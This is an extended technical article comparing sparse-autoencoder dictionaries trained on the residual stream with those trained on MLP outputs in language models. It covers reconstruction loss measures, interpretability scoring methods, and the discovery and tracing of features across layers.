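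Deleting an MLP's output shows how much the other paths can make up for. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, deletion raises the loss by 0.045, while splicing in the residual reconstruction, which recovers 99.8% of the loss, raises it by 0.064. At layer 20, deletion raises the loss slightly more than the residual splice does, by 0.146 against 0.119. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting the layer 16 MLP output raises the loss by 0.04, about a fifth as much as the residual splice does. In two of these three layers, an MLP dictionary that output only zeros would therefore have a lower delta loss than a trained residual dictionary, so a low delta loss on an MLP output is weak evidence that the dictionary is good.

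### Llama Scope's claim about delta loss

The delta-loss plots of He and colleagues contradict their claim that residual dictionaries generally do better on every measure. With 32K latents, the delta-loss axis covers roughly 0.05 to 2 for the residual stream, 0.02 to 0.2 for MLP outputs and 0.001 to 0.01 for attention outputs. With 128K latents, the residual axis covers roughly 0.02 to 1, and the MLP axis hardly changes.

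The delta-loss axes of the residual and MLP-output plots overlap, so some residual dictionaries in early layers might do better than some MLP-output dictionaries. A separate plot of three residual layers shows delta losses of about 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15 and 0.3 to 0.54 at layer 23. Every residual dictionary at layer 23 therefore has a higher delta loss than any MLP-output dictionary at any layer.

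Perhaps the team generalised from the other two measures. The claim might hold for loss recovered, but the paper defines its measure as the difference between the two losses. Llama 3.1 8B therefore fits the Gemma pattern on delta loss, including the rise with depth. This also leaves less of a residual advantage for cross-layer superposition to explain.

Delta loss can also vary considerably with the model and the text, even for the same dictionary. The 128K residual dictionary for layer 15 raises the loss by 0.162 in the base model, but by only 0.090 on chat text in the version that Meta fine-tuned to follow instructions. He and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the dictionary better suited to the chat model, since the chat task may be more robust to the disturbance. Lieberum and colleagues found that splicing a dictionary into a chat model sometimes even lowered its loss on the users'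 messages, probably because the model was never trained to predict them. They also found that the increase in loss was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. A comparison of sites therefore needs to use the same model and the same text.

### When loss recovered reverses the ranking

Loss recovered often favours the residual stream where delta loss favours the MLP output. The residual stream's score is almost automatically high because ablating it raises the loss so much. For example, the residual dictionary with 16K latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B has an L0 of 80 and leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. According to its page on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionaries, (*gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*), the model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 with the reconstruction and 12.44 with the site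 ablated. Delta loss is therefore 0.11, and loss recovered is 1 − 0.11/9.50, or about 99%.

The ablated loss of 12.44 is about what a model would get if it gave every token the same probability. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so that loss would be ln 256,000, or 12.45. A score of 99% means that the dictionary has closed 99% of the gap between the ablated loss and the full model's loss, but most of that gap is easy to close.

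Loss recovered divides delta loss by the rise in loss that ablation causes, so the residual dictionary scores higher whenever the ratio of the two delta losses (residual to MLP) is smaller than the ratio of the two ablation rises. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, splicing in the residual reconstruction raises loss 9.5 times as much as splicing in the MLP reconstruction, but ablating the residual stream raises it 117 times as much as ablating the MLP output. The residual dictionary therefore scores higher, at 99.3% against 91.4%, and would still match the MLP dictionary if its delta loss were 12 times as large. At layers 6 and 13, the residual dictionary also has both the higher delta loss and the higher loss recovered. At layer 27, where the model needs its last MLP, the MLP dictionary does better on both measures.

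Setting the residual stream to zero can produce a higher loss than uniform guessing. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, it produces a loss of 30.4, compared with 12.5 for uniform guessing. A residual dictionary so bad that it reduced the model to uniform guessing would therefore still recover 64% of the loss at that layer. Replacing the site with its mean activation is a gentler ablation, but Lieberum and colleagues note that this too does far more harm on the residual stream than at a single layer, so the denominators would remain unequal.

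Gao and colleagues object to the zero-ablation baseline on the same grounds. They propose measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to match the spliced model's loss. Their largest dictionary has 16 million latents and decomposes GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the model. It recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

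The compute measure makes the damage much easier to judge, but it doesn't make the comparison between the two sites fair. For a given model and text, a higher loss always corresponds to less compute, so this measure ranks dictionaries exactly as delta loss does. It therefore prevents the reversal but leaves the MLP's built-in advantage in place.

A commenter on Bloom's post used a rougher version of the same idea, estimating that a loss increase of 0.3, close to the worst of the GPT-2 results, is about the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Bloom welcomed the comparison, but another commenter pointed out that the Pythia and GPT-2 losses come from different texts and different ways of splitting text into tokens, so they aren't directly comparable.

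### Comparing the sites on equal terms

There are at least two ways to make the comparison fairer, and they answer different questions.

The first is to match the size of the error in the stream by adding only a fraction t of the residual error, so that the model runs on r(i) + t·e. In the example with ρ = 1/25 and equal FVU, t = 0.2 would make the residual error the same length as the MLP error. Any remaining difference in delta loss would come from the directions of the errors and from how they relate to the text. Random errors of the same length would be a useful control. This test would show whether one kind of dictionary misses things that affect the loss more. It wouldn't show which dictionary is the better replacement, because using a residual dictionary adds its full error to the stream.

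The second is to match how much of the model's computation the dictionaries cover. A single residual stream dictionary reconstructs the sum of the embedding and all attention and MLP outputs so far. The MLP equivalent is to splice in dictionaries for every MLP up to the same layer at once. This comparison still slightly favours the MLP dictionaries, because the attention outputs and the embedding stay intact.

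With the invented numbers from before, each MLP splice disturbs the stream by 0.8% of its variance. If the errors of 25 splices are unrelated, their squared lengths add up to 20%, the same as for the single residual splice. The total is larger if the errors partly point in the same direction, which could easily happen when several layers write pieces of one feature and each layer's dictionary misses the piece that layer writes.

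The Gemma-7B table allows a crude estimate of how much splicing every MLP up to layer 20 would raise the loss. The MLP splices at layers 6, 13 and 20 raise it by 0.015 on average. Layers are counted from 0, so there are 21 MLPs up to and including layer 20. If the three are typical and the increases add, splicing all 21 would raise the loss by about 0.33, nearly three times as much as the residual splice at layer 20. It would also involve well over a thousand active latents per token instead of 67. In Pythia-2.8B, the same estimate is lower for the MLPs than for the residual stream. MLP splices at an L0 of roughly 50 to 70 add about 0.007 each, so the 17 MLPs up to layer 16 would together add 0.12, against 0.19 for the residual dictionary. That residual dictionary had lost 62% of its latents, however, so a better one might close the gap.

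Adding up the loss increases from individual dictionaries is the weakest step in these estimates, because errors could compound when the dictionaries are used together. Once the first dictionary has changed the stream, the next layer computes its output from an altered input, and the next dictionary has to reconstruct activations unlike those it trained on. One way to isolate compounding is to record the MLP outputs from a normal run, reconstruct them, and insert the reconstructions into a second run. Each dictionary then reconstructs normal activations, and only the sum of the errors reaches the stream. The loss due to compounding is the difference between the loss in this second run and the loss when all the dictionaries are spliced into a single run as usual.

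The suites' delta losses were all measured with one dictionary spliced in at a time. The commenter who compared GPT-2 with Pythia asked what would happen with all of Bloom's residual dictionaries spliced in at once, and suspected that the errors would add up, possibly worse than linearly. Adding the 12 delta losses gives about 1.7, which would raise the loss from 3.3 to 5.0. The increase could be smaller if every dictionary misses roughly the same part of the stream, because the first would remove that part and the later ones would have less left to remove. Bloom had not tried more than one dictionary at a time, but had looked once or twice at the activations after a splice and found that errors from earlier layers propagated.

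### Training on the model's predictions

Reconstruction training penalises every error of a given length equally, including errors that later layers would ignore. End-to-end fine-tuning also takes into account what the error does to the model's output. McDougall and colleagues apply it to a few of their dictionaries after ordinary training, following methods by Braun and colleagues (2024) and Karvonen (2025). The objective is

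(MSE + αβ·KL) ÷ (1 + β), with α = MSE ÷ (KL + 10⁻⁸).

MSE is the squared reconstruction error. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the spliced model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's and is zero if they are identical. The researcher chooses β, and β = 0 gives ordinary reconstruction training.

The factor α makes the two terms comparable in size. Training treats α as a constant when calculating gradients, so a 1% reduction in KL counts β times as much as a 1% reduction in MSE, whatever their absolute values. An MLP splice typically has a very small KL, so with a fixed weight the KL term would have almost no influence there, but it could dominate on the residual stream. With α, the same β gives KL the same priority relative to MSE at both sites.

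Fine-tuning could reduce delta loss by a larger absolute amount on the residual stream, because the delta loss there is larger to begin with. It can't remove the asymmetry, since a residual dictionary still has to represent everything that later layers will read. McDougall and colleagues don't report losses from before and after fine-tuning, so we can't yet tell from their suite how much the method narrows the gap between the sites.

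A lower delta loss after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily mean that the reconstruction preserves more of the original computation. The KL term depends only on the final predictions, so a dictionary could improve it by making the later layers reach the same predictions in a different way. Keeping MSE in the objective limits this, because MSE penalizes reconstructions that are far from the original activation.

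### How much loss is acceptable

Researchers discussing Bloom's post disagreed about whether the higher loss from residual splices is a problem. The answer depends on what the dictionary is for. One side regarded good predictions on all kinds of text as a minimum requirement. A commenter on this side argued that a model has limited parameters, so it must reuse general algorithms across many tasks. If a dictionary explains each narrow task well but fails on text as a whole, it has probably not found the variables that those algorithms use, and explanations based on it may fail on new prompts. The commenter gave the extreme case of a single token, where one direction reconstructs every activation perfectly without explaining anything.

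The other side replied that explaining a narrow behaviour, or monitoring a model for signs of lying, doesn't require a spliced model that performs about as well as the original. One commenter also suggested that a large model might consist mostly of crude rules of thumb, in which case there would be fewer general algorithms to miss, but conceded that either view would be hard to prove.

A small experiment from the same discussion supports a middle position. It involved an attention head that attends to "Mary" but not "John" in a prompt containing both names. Keeping only the three most active residual latents preserved this behaviour, but the head needed more latents when the experimenter replaced "John" with "Martha", a name much more like "Mary". The accuracy a reconstruction needs therefore depends on how fine a distinction the model has to make, and an average delta loss over ordinary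 text mixes easy distinctions with hard ones.

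## Are the latents of one site easier to interpret?

Published interpretability scores differ little between the two sites. Human raters found no detectable difference in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, residual latents scored two to four percentage points higher than MLP-output latents on automated tests. A gap of that size could come from how often the latents fire or from the design of the tests.

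### How researchers score a latent

In the simplest method, a human rater reads texts in which a latent fires, with the active tokens highlighted, and decides whether one explanation covers them. This is slow, and raters disagree with each other.

Simulation replaces the rater with a language model. The model reads texts in which the latent fires and writes an explanation. A model then predicts the latent's activation on every token from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Bills and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 for single neurons. It takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually test each latent on a few texts, many of them chosen because the latent fires strongly there.

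*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) proposed tests that take less compute and have yes-or-no answers. In detection, a model reads the explanation and picks out the texts in which the latent fires. In fuzzing, the model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. Guessing scores about 0.5 on either test.

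Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same explanation. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the explanation was roughly "verbs that link a subject to further information". It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked tokens were such verbs, but only 0.43 on detection because nearly every text contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't specify which ones activate the latent.

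The team compared the automated scores with human judgements of 81 explanations and found rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores are therefore good enough for comparing averages over many latents, but less suitable for judging a single one.

### Weak activations and easy negatives

A latent's strongest activations often make it look more specific than it is. Paulo's team describes a latent whose strongest examples all concern physical, chemical or digital buffers, but which also fires on "buff" and the name "Buffy". An explanation based on the strongest examples scored 0.74 on detection, while one based on the full range of activations scored 0.93. But the model that writes the explanations can also do worse with the full range. For a latent about food, it wrote a vague explanation about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while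 the explanation based on the strongest examples scored 0.89.

Some detection tests include few weak activations. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, uses 14 texts per latent: ten random ones, the two with the strongest activations, and two sampled in proportion to activation. A judge that rejected every text would be right about 71% of the time. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of language models that generate text by diffusion, uses a similar mix. Paulo and colleagues instead use 100 texts in which the latent fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 in which it doesn't. The same judge would be right 50% of the time on this test, so accuracies from the two designs aren't directly comparable.

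A test can also be too easy if the texts in which the latent does not fire are chosen at random. Most latents fire in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random text rarely resembles one in which the latent fires, and a vague explanation may be enough to tell the two apart.

### Human ratings by site

Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected ratings of 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B for their study of Gated SAEs. The residual stream, MLP outputs and attention each contributed 114 latents. The raters, who were authors or their colleagues, answered "No", "Maybe" or "Yes" to whether a latent was interpretable, judging mainly by its strongest activations. They did not know which site each latent came from, except that they rated Gemma's attention latents separately.

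A test for differences between the sites gave p = 0.92, which means that chance alone would usually produce differences at least as large as those observed. The same ratings were precise enough to reveal differences between layers in Gemma-7B (p = 0.003), but they could have missed a small difference between sites. If the answers are scored as 0, 1 and 2, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8, the difference between two sites' averages has a standard error of about 0.11, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of 0.2 points.

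The training method may matter more than the site. Raters scored Gated latents 0.40 points higher than latents from ordinary ReLU dictionaries on MLP outputs (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.63), but 0.07 points lower on the residual stream (−0.28 to 0.12). Switching to Gated SAEs therefore raised the scores of MLP-output latents by 0.47 points relative to residual ones, enough to reverse a modest difference between the sites. However, the evidence that the benefit depends on the site is fairly weak (p = 0.047).

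For the later JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose 81 of their Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, three of different sparsity for each combination of site, layer and SAE design. Each of five raters judged one latent per dictionary, which gives 405 ratings, or 135 per site. The raters saw examples from the full range of activations and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether the latent mostly represented a single concept. The SAE designs received about equal ratings, but the team reports the ratings only by design, so we can't tell from them whether people found one site's latents easier to interpret.

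### Automated scores by site

The JumpReLU study also ran simulation on 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries, or roughly 50,000 per site. With samples this large, random error from the choice of latents is negligible. The team plots the scores by site and layer and notes that layer 20 and the attention dictionaries seem to do worst, but does not comment on any difference between the residual stream and MLP outputs.

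These simulation scores have two weaknesses for comparing sites. Google's Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, so the scores don't show whether the explanations hold for new text. The averages also combine dictionaries with very different L0.

Paulo and colleagues report separate scores for residual and MLP-output latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows median scores, with interquartile ranges in brackets.

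| What the explanations describe | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP-output latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131K latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16K latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32 most active neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
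| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

In Llama, the residual stream's lead over MLP outputs in median score is probably more than sampling noise. The paper's test set has just over 500 latents. If each Llama median comes from about that many, the spread of scores implies a standard error of roughly 0.01 for the difference between two medians. The lead is then about two standard errors on fuzzing and between three and four on detection.

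Residual latents are only slightly easier to interpret than MLP-output latents. If the fuzzing scores are roughly normally distributed, a random residual latent would outscore a random MLP-output latent about 55% of the time. The gap in scores is about as large as the gap between Gemma dictionaries of the two widths. Both kinds of latent are far more interpretable than neurons.

It is also unclear how closely the two Llama dictionaries match. The paper does not report their L0, and it gives their width as 262K latents in one place and 65K in another. It says that residual latents also score higher in Gemma 2 9B, but it lists separate MLP scores only for Llama.

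The team has released explanations for 16K dictionaries at both sites of Gemma 2 9B, so a second comparison would be fairly easy. At layer 22, the residual dictionary has an L0 of 35 and the MLP-output dictionary has an L0 of 34, so the difference in sparsity would hardly affect the result there.

The reports on Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2 can't settle the question, because both give interpretability scores only for residual latents. For Llama Scope, He and colleagues scored 768 latents from layers 7, 15 and 23. GPT-4o read the 20 strongest examples for each latent, described the pattern and rated its consistency from 1 to 5. About 10% of latents received a 1, meaning no discernible pattern, and a manual check of a subset gave similar results. The researchers acknowledge that this method ignores weak activations. GPT-4o also didn't predict anything from its descriptions, so its ratings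 aren't comparable with detection scores. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues reported detection scores for residual latents at four layers of Gemma 3 1B.

### Firing frequency, L0 and width

In those Gemma 3 results, latents that fire rarely are slightly easier to explain. The JumpReLU study also found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable. If one site's latents fire more often, that site may score worse for this reason alone.

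Average frequency follows directly from L0 and width. L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies, so in a dictionary with M latents, of which a share a is alive, the living latents fire on average on this share of tokens:

average frequency = L0 ÷ (a × M).

Dead latents can therefore make a large difference. The Gated dictionaries for layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B have equal width and similar L0, but the residual-stream dictionary has far more dead latents. Its living latents each fire on about one token in 1,080, compared with about one in 2,540 for the MLP-output dictionary. If rarer latents are easier to explain in Pythia too, the MLP-output dictionary has an advantage here that comes from the training run.

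Frequency may also explain why wider dictionaries sometimes score better. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, the 131K Gemma dictionary scored three or four points higher than the 16K one. At equal L0, a dictionary with eight times as many latents has latents that fire one eighth as often on average. However, McDougall and colleagues found that neither width nor L0 had a significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B. A fair comparison of sites should therefore match width and L0, then compare latents that fire about equally often.

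Even then, the rarest latents may go unscored because they have too few examples. In a sample of ten million tokens, about 30% of the latents in the 131K Gemma dictionary fired no more than 200 times, and 15% never fired. *DLM-Scope* excludes latents with fewer than an estimated 15 activations. If one site has more rare latents than the other, a cut-off like this excludes a larger share of that site's dictionary.

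Very frequent latents cause the opposite problem. In the JumpReLU study, they make up less than 0.06% of a dictionary, or at most 78 latents out of 131,072, so a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none or one. Yet of 70 latents that each fire on more than 10% of tokens, more than seven are active on an average token. Averaging scores over randomly chosen latents can therefore make a dictionary look more readable than someone inspecting a particular prompt would find it. Weighting each latent's score by how often it fires would correct this.

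### Explanations based on text

Explanations written from input text may favour the residual stream. In the earlier example of "this text is in French", "French text" describes the residual latent well. It describes the MLP-output latent less well, because whether this MLP adds to the signal may depend on what earlier layers have written, which a reader can't see in the text.

Random negatives would hide most of this difficulty. Suppose that one text in 100 is French and that the MLP-output latent fires in half of the French texts. The explanation "French text" is then wrong for the other half. But among 100 random texts in which the latent doesn't fire, only about 0.5 would be French. In a test with 100 positives and 100 negatives, the explanation would score 99.75% with random negatives and 50% if all the negatives were French.

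The residual stream's small lead in Llama may therefore understate how much harder it is to say when an MLP-output latent fires. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding harder negatives using latents with similar decoder directions. To compare sites, one could also choose texts in which the residual latent fires but its MLP-output counterpart doesn't.

Short examples could favour MLP-output latents instead. Paulo's team shows the explaining model excerpts of 32 tokens, and expects this to work poorly for latents that depend on longer contexts. MLP-output latents may be less affected, since Lieberum and colleagues suspect that MLPs deal mostly with short stretches of text.

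### Explanations based on effects

A latent can have a clear effect on the model's output even if no simple description fits the texts in which it fires. For example, one residual latent at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but its detection score is only 0.6.

For such cases, Paulo and colleagues propose intervention scoring. They strengthen a latent while the model writes, then measure how much more probable the explanation seems to a second model after it reads the altered text:

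S = average of log p(explanation | altered text) − average of log p(explanation | normal text).

A strong enough intervention makes almost any latent's effect obvious, so the comparison used interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by the same amount. At layer 32, residual latents with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Text-based tests such as fuzzing therefore miss some latents whose effects are easy to describe.

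In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use the model's weights to interpret a latent's inputs and outputs. They compare its encoder direction with the token embeddings to find which input tokens activate it. They then multiply its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, to find which output tokens the latent promotes.

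In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of latents that promote a coherent group of tokens rises from almost zero in the early layers to over half in the last. The share that recognise a coherent group of input tokens starts high and becomes negligible after the first third of the model. Interventions in Llama and Gemma 2 9B supported the analysis of promoted tokens. In 88% to 100% of pairs, switching off a latent that promotes a coherent group changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable latent that does not. Text-based scores may therefore undervalue more latents in late layers than in early ones, so a comparison of sites should use the same layers for both.

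Only the output side of this method carries over directly to MLP-output dictionaries. Their encoders read what the MLP has produced, so a match with a token's embedding doesn't show that the token activates the latent. (A transcoder's encoder reads the MLP's input, so there the comparison with embeddings makes more sense.)

Adding a vector αd to an MLP's output has exactly the same effect on later layers as adding αd to the residual stream just after that MLP. An explanation of how a direction affects the model's output therefore applies equally at both sites. If such effects are easier to explain for one dictionary's latents, that must be because the two dictionaries contain different directions.

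One could therefore compare the sites more cleanly by taking pairs of residual and MLP-output latents from the same layer with nearly the same decoder direction, and scoring both with text-based explanations. Adding equal amounts of either direction would have nearly the same effect on the model, so a difference in scores would show which site's latents have firing patterns that are easier to describe.

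## Which site suits the discovery of features?

The residual stream is usually the better site for a first inventory of the concepts in a model. One dictionary there covers whatever the embedding and earlier layers have written, unless another layer has since erased it. MLP outputs are more useful for finding where a concept enters the stream. Some researchers also prefer MLP outputs, arguing that dictionaries for neighbouring residual layers relearn the same latents while those for neighbouring MLPs do not. The claim about residual layers is partly right, but the study they cite for the claim about MLPs did not test it.

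### One dictionary for everything written so far

Finding what a model represents after layer 20 takes one dictionary if it is trained on the residual stream. With MLP outputs it takes 21, one per layer, and these still leave out the embedding and the outputs of attention. A residual dictionary also handles cross-layer superposition better, because one latent can represent the whole feature. A researcher working with MLP outputs has to find several weak latents and recognize that they belong together.

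*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes much the same case and adds that residual latents can help show how the model transforms features during a run. It also suggests that the stream's middle layers hold highly abstract features. The largest project it describes is Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which found millions of features in the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, including some related to bias, sycophancy, deception and power-seeking.

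Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) point out in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that the Anthropic team also believes models may encode some concepts through simultaneous activations in several layers. A residual dictionary helps with such concepts only if their parts have combined in the stream by the layer on which the dictionary is trained.

Later releases have also favoured the residual stream. The widest dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for Gemma 3 decompose only that site, as do all the dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). *Qwen-Scope* has 544 dictionaries, two for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each dictionary has between 32K and 128K latents, of which 50 or 100 are active on each token.

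The Qwen team uses these dictionaries to find the causes of faults, among other things. In one case, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer and found a Chinese-language latent, number 6159, near the top. When they suppressed it during generation, the model answered entirely in English. A residual dictionary suits this kind of search because the researcher doesn't need to know in advance which component caused the fault.

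The same team also compares benchmarks without running a whole panel of models on them. For each question, it lists the latents that are active at the last token. The union of these lists over all N questions is the benchmark's fingerprint:

F(D) = F(x₁) ∪ F(x₂) ∪ … ∪ F(x_N).

A benchmark is redundant if further questions soon stop adding latents to its fingerprint, and two benchmarks test similar things if their fingerprints overlap heavily. Fingerprinting a benchmark of N questions takes N runs of one model, whereas testing M models on it takes M × N runs. With 50 active latents per question, a benchmark of 1,000 questions could activate as few as 50 latents or as many as every latent in a 32K dictionary.

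The choice of site probably matters here, because by the last token attention has brought information from the whole question into the residual stream at that position, while a single MLP's output there may contain little of it. Overlap between the latents of two questions can still be hard to interpret. In the team's example of near-duplicates from the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, one question asks for the percentage of blue spools of thread and the other for the percentage of red socks. These could share latents because both involve percentages, or just because both mention colours.

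### What a single layer leaves out

A residual dictionary covers the stream at one depth, and much of what the stream holds there is gone a few layers later. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner et al., 2024) measured the turnover in GPT-2 small, using Bloom's residual dictionaries of about 25,000 latents per layer. A latent counted as passed on if its activations over 10 million tokens had a correlation of at least 0.95 with those of some latent in the next layer. By this standard, more than half of the latents appear or disappear at each layer, and the share reaches 80% in the later layers.

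A latent could seem to disappear because the next dictionary failed to learn it, but then its direction should still be present in that dictionary's error term. The team looked for such latents and found no sign of them, so it suspects that the features split or merged with others.

Some of the new latents look like combinations of old ones. For instance, a layer 2 latent for mentions of Estonia almost never fires unless two layer 1 latents do, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A researcher who examined only layer 1 might not find a latent for Estonia itself.

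Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, object to using the same layer for every token, because the layer that matters most for a prediction may differ from token to token. Their method scores each layer by multiplying the stream vector by the gradient of the next token's log-probability, then trains a single dictionary on vectors from each token's highest-scoring layer. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with 64 active latents, replacing the stream vectors with their reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20, while an ordinary dictionary at layer 11 raised it by 0.10.

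Those loss figures are hard to interpret because the method uses the true next token to choose the layer, even during testing. Zeng and colleagues stress that the vector it reconstructs comes from an ordinary run, but the choice of layer can still carry information about that token. The objection to a fixed layer doesn't depend on these figures. Anyone who wants a full inventory of features from the residual stream has to examine several depths, which raises the question of how much work the extra dictionaries repeat.

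### Repeated latents in neighbouring layers

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) write that dictionaries for nearby residual layers learn very similar features, which wastes training compute, while those for nearby MLPs learn disjoint sets. They therefore suggest that anyone planning to train several dictionaries should consider transcoders on the MLPs instead of dictionaries on the residual stream.

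The paper cited for this contrast is *Mechanistic Permutability*, in which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) compared only residual dictionaries. They matched the latents of one Gemma 2 2B layer one to one with those of another, minimising the squared difference between their weights. Before matching, they multiplied each decoder direction by the latent's activation threshold, because the stream's vectors grow with depth. A language model then compared the written descriptions of the paired latents and rated them as different (1), possibly the same (2) or the same (3).

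Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the ratings fell gradually, but the similarity remained significant for about five layers. Before layer 10, almost no pairs had the same meaning. This may be partly due to the dictionaries, since their L0 varies sharply between early layers, from 141 in layer 2 to 59 in layer 3, for example. When Balagansky and colleagues chose early dictionaries with more similar L0, the matched latents predicted the next layer's stream better.

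They also used the matching to skip a layer. They encoded the stream at one layer, replaced each latent with its match in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result with that dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this raised the loss only slightly. This is weak evidence that the dictionaries repeat each other's features, because passing on the first layer's reconstruction without any matching worked at least as well. The experiment mostly confirms that a single layer changes the stream only slightly.

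The GPT-2 study suggests less repetition. If exactly half of the latents in each layer after the first were new, the 12 dictionaries would contain about 24,600 latents from the first layer and 12,300 new ones from each of the other 11, or 160,000 distinct latents out of 295,000 (54%). More than half were new, so the actual percentage was higher. But a correlation of 0.95 is a strict test, and two latents with the same description could easily fail it. The redundancy of residual dictionaries therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same latent.

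Lawson's team tried to avoid the repetition by training one dictionary on the residual stream of every layer at once. On Pythia models, with 32 active latents, the dictionary's FVU was between 0.08 and 0.11, comparable to that of single-layer dictionaries. Across 10 million tokens, individual latents fired at several different layers, as expected if neighbouring layers share features.

On any one token, though, a latent was often active at only a single layer, whereas Lawson and colleagues had expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. The variance in the layer at which a latent fires was about a hundred times greater across tokens than within one token. One possible reason for the single-layer activity is the limit of 32 active latents, since a feature that stays in the stream can be left out when later layers write stronger ones. In larger models, latents stayed active over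 more layers.

McDougall's team ran into the problem when building dictionaries that span several layers. They first tried joining latents from existing single-layer dictionaries, but this picked latents in different layers that represented more or less the same concept. They then worked upwards from the earliest layer and, for each latent chosen, excluded the most similar latents in later layers. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. They don't report how many duplicates there were or whether the duplicates were worse at one site than another.

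### Do neighbouring MLPs learn different latents?

It's plausible that dictionaries trained on different layers' MLP outputs are disjoint, since each MLP output contains only what that layer adds. But if cross-layer superposition is common, several MLPs write along the same direction, and their dictionaries should share latents. The two standard arguments therefore conflict, because the more often features are spread over layers, which favours the residual stream, the less disjoint the MLP dictionaries can be.

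This is easy to check with the public suites. For each latent in an MLP-output dictionary, one could find the most similar decoder direction in the next layer's MLP-output dictionary, then repeat this for residual dictionaries of equal width and L0.

The results would need a baseline, because even two dictionaries trained on the same activations learn some different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32K latents on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, changing only the random starting weights. Matching the latents across the two dictionaries split them into those with a close counterpart and "orphans", whose nearest match was usually unrelated in meaning. The share with a counterpart tended to be higher in smaller dictionaries and smaller models.

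If 40% of latents recur in the next MLP, that would suggest the two layers have different features if 90% recur when training is repeated on the same layer. If only 45% recur in the repeated runs, most of the mismatch between layers could come from variation in training. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeated runs with different random seeds for one combination of width and L0 at its four main depths, which could supply this baseline for both sites.

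### Tracing where a latent comes from

Dictionaries from the two sites are most useful together. Their decoder directions belong to the same space, so a researcher can compare them directly. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) make this comparison in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* to work out whether a residual latent was present before a layer or whether the layer wrote it.

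Let f be the decoder direction of a residual latent after some layer. The method finds the highest cosine similarity between f and any decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries: the previous layer's residual stream (s_R), the current layer's MLP output (s_M) and its attention output (s_A). With unit vectors, the cosine is just the dot product, so the calculation needs no text and no run of the model. The scores suggest an origin:

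| s_R | s_M or s_A | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The latent was already in the stream |
| High | High | It was in the stream, and this layer modified it |
| Low | High | This layer created it |
| Low | Low | Matching can't explain it |

The researchers applied the method to the 16K dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope's attention dictionaries decompose vectors of a different length, so they had to train their own on the attention output. In one example, they followed a particle physics latent from layer 24 back through the model. The latent they reached at layer 7 has a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP latent about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 to its best match in the previous residual layer, a latent about dark matter. At layer 17, the residual latent has a similarity of 0.79 to an MLP latent about gauge theories and 0.48 to its best match in the previous residual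 layer. The MLPs at these two layers seem to have changed the concept, first towards measurement and then towards theory.

These scores describe only directions, so in the earlier "French" example the cosines are the same whether the MLP adds to the signal or leaves it alone. A high s_M means that the MLP's dictionary has a latent that can write this direction, but the activations are needed to tell whether it did so on a given token. Taking the highest cosine also misses erasure, because an MLP latent that removes "French" has a cosine of −1. A researcher would also have to look for strongly negative values.

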